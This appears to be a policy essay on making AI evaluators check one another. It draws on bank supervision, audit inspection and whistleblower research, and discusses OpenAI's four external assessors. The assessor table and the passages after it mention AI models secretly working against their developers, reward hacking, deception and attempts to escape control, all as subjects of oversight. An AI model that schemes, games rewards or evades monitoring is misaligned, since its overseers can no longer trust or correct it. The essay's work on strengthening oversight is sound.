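American banks with state licences have both a state supervisor and a federal one. The two take turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and rate them from 1 (best) to 5 under the same rules. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to see whether the supervisors applied the rules the same way.

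Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors then raised ratings more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades. When a federal supervisor was in charge, banks also reported worse loans and lower profits, and held more capital relative to their risks.

Under the rotation, each bank faces both supervisors in turn, on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't arrange for the more lenient one to arrive in a bad year. If a bank's rating repeatedly falls under one supervisor and rises under the other, the likely cause is the supervisors. A simple comparison of state-supervised and federally supervised banks could not have shown this, because banks choose their licences and weak banks might choose lenient supervisors.

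The study also found more bank failures where state supervisors were more lenient, which suggests that the federal supervisors were usually more accurate. This evidence is weaker because it compares states, which may differ in other ways.

Agarwal and colleagues attributed state supervisors' leniency to greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Governments that want their own AI companies to succeed have a similar economic reason for leniency, so an institute from another country could be a useful second examiner.

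Alternating between overseers works better for banks than for AI models. If one evaluator examined a developer's model in March and another examined its successor in September, nobody could tell whether differences in their findings came from the evaluators or the models. To check one another, the evaluators would need to examine the same version at about the same time, without seeing each other's drafts.

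### What OpenAI's four assessors examine

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four assessors access, more than most developers have at once, but assessors can check one another only where their work overlaps. The table lists the scopes Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement and the terms Apollo Research and Transluce published. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour, and "reward hacking" means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

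| Assessor | Main question | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | One training run in the first phase |
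| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks; can publish results only on released models |

No two of the overseers have the same main question. Apollo and METR come closest, since Apollo asks whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and METR looks for misbehaviour in one training run. If Apollo's evidence comes from that run, their findings could contradict each other. The published scopes don't establish that it does, and Apollo complains that OpenAI has limited it to part of one model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer even to its own question.

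A better opportunity to compare two overseers' findings may come later. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again, and Apollo plans to study whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to escape control. If OpenAI gave both teams the same model and monitoring records, readers would get two opinions on the same important question.

Goodfire helps AI developers more than it checks them. Its findings go mainly to the people who train the models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that a developer might buy has an unusually strong reason to please that developer.

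Dividing the work lets a small number of experts cover more ground, but OpenAI's four assessors still don't cover everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three subjects: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's assessors concentrate on alignment and monitoring, and none has security controls and permissions as its main subject. The paper also recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, whereas Transluce has six weeks.

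In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked companies to give several evaluators access and let them explain how their conclusions differ. This is a good rule, but the Forum asked for evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas", and a developer could satisfy that with one evaluator for each area. Those evaluators would have few conclusions to compare because they would be answering different questions.

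OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could fairly easily have the four assessors check one another. Transluce will give the committee an unredacted report and can take complaints to it directly. The committee could ask all four for unredacted reports. Before each major release, it could also choose one question and have two assessors answer it separately. It should then publish any disagreement, with the assessors' names, even if it has to leave out some of the evidence.

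### How much does another opinion add?

The benefit of using several reviewers depends on whether they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss one serious fault in five, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125.

Now suppose that they share a funder or an outlook, and that one fault in ten is of a kind none of them thinks to look for. Each reviewer still misses one fault in five overall. They therefore miss one in nine of the remaining faults, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three miss a fault is now:

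**0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101**

That is about one in ten, more than twelve times the risk if errors were independent. Nobody could detect the difference by looking at each reviewer's record separately, because each record is as good as before.

| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss a fault |
|---|---|
| One | 20% |
| Three with independent errors | 0.8% |
| Three with a shared blind spot | 10.1% |
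| Ten with the same blind spot | 10.0% |
| Three with the blind spot, plus one outsider who misses 30% | 3.0% |

Adding seven more like-minded reviewers barely reduces the risk, while adding one outsider cuts it by more than two-thirds, even though the outsider is worse at the job. This works only if the outsider's errors are independent of the others'. The same arithmetic applies to dishonesty if the blind spot consists of faults that all the reviewers would rather not report.

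Working separately does not guarantee independent errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without working together. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases. Individual programs rarely failed, but several failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

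Bak-Coleman shows that many AI evaluators share staff and funders, so they have more in common than those students did. A developer choosing a fourth evaluator might therefore learn more from a bank-security team or a group of academic sceptics than from another AI safety organisation, even if the newcomers needed several weeks to learn how the models work.

More reviewers also produce more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of safe models, three independent reviewers will raise at least one false alarm on 14% of them. A single alarm should therefore lead to a quick recheck before anyone decides to cancel a release.

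### Who inspects the evaluators?

American audit firms used to review one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, which Andersen announced in January 2002, a month after its client Enron went bankrupt. A firm has a reason to go easy on competitors that will soon review it. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum would face the same incentive if they inspected each other.

For auditors of listed companies, Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They choose some of each firm's work, read the files and check whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion, without repeating a whole audit.

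In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some from countries that let the Board inspect them and some from countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett also found a benefit using a different comparison in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). Share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the Board began overseeing their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

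Inspection burdens a small profession. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms. Those that left tended to be the worse ones, so investors probably gained. AI has too few evaluators to lose them on anything like that scale, so an inspector would have to keep the paperwork light.

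The inspectors can also be captured. In 2019, the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that it had used stolen lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect. A Board employee took confidential information with him when he joined KPMG, and others at the Board later leaked more. KPMG used it to improve its audit files before inspectors arrived.

An inspector of AI evaluators should therefore randomly choose which assessments to examine and announce the choice only after the evaluator has finished. It also needs to make its own departing staff wait before taking jobs at evaluators or developers. Two or three inspections a year might be enough, given how few assessments there are. As in Gujarat, the prospect of a repeat check should affect even the work that nobody rechecks.

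The inspector must be able to read what the developer redacted, or it will see only the evidence readers already have. It should also publish its criticisms. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. That gives firms a good reason to fix them, but a 60-day deadline would be more useful in AI, because several new models may appear within a year.

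### Employees who know already

An inspector has to find a problem that some of the developer's employees may already know about. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. But most employees whose names became public said their employers had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their jobs.

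OpenAI's terms make it hard for employees to approach an assessor discreetly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who fears retaliation will probably not make contact. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

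Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction is more reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo can still use an employee's tip to decide which records to request, provided the employee can give the tip safely.

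California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, whether to the authorities or to colleagues responsible for dealing with it, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them internally. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else may have to rely on more general laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what could go wrong with an AI model is not illegal.

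The legislature should extend whistleblower protection to everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and the protection should cover reports to an embedded evaluator as well. Contracts should not require the evaluator to reveal who made a report. A developer needs to protect its secrets, but a report to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement puts them at much less risk than a report to a journalist.

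Rewards for whistleblowers might also help. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they could often claim a share of any money the government recovered, and 14% of those in other industries. Such rewards join interest with duty, as Bentham advised, but there would be less money to share in AI cases. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so an employee who received 30% would get at most $300,000, far less than some employees' shares are worth. Larger rewards would attract more false reports. Protecting employees' jobs and shares is likely to matter more than offering rewards.

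### Critics with opposed interests

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that two people paid to defend opposite sides may find more evidence than one neutral investigator. If the reward depends on changing the decision, a neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides can end up recommending no change and may earn nothing for the extra work. An advocate benefits from every good argument for their own side. But advocates hide evidence that hurts their case, so the method works best when the other side can find it.

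Competing developers are obvious candidates to check each other's models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from tests each had run on the other's publicly available models. Each had a commercial reason to look for faults and the knowledge to find them, but also a reason to hold back, because the other was about to publish its own results. Neither would gain much by exposing a weakness they shared, particularly if it might lead to stricter laws for the whole industry.

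For the most important decisions, an oversight body could instead appoint two small teams of outsiders. One would look for evidence that an evaluator had understated the danger, and the other for evidence that it had exaggerated. Both teams would see the same unredacted evidence and receive the same fee whatever the decision, with a modest bonus for finding relevant evidence that the evaluator had overlooked. Each would have a week to reply to the other, so a team that left out an inconvenient record would risk having the other team point it out.

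Somebody still has to decide which team is right. Bentham's objection to boards is strongest here, because a committee could use the disagreement as an excuse for doing nothing. One named official should decide by a fixed date and publish the reasons, including why the losing team's best evidence was not enough.
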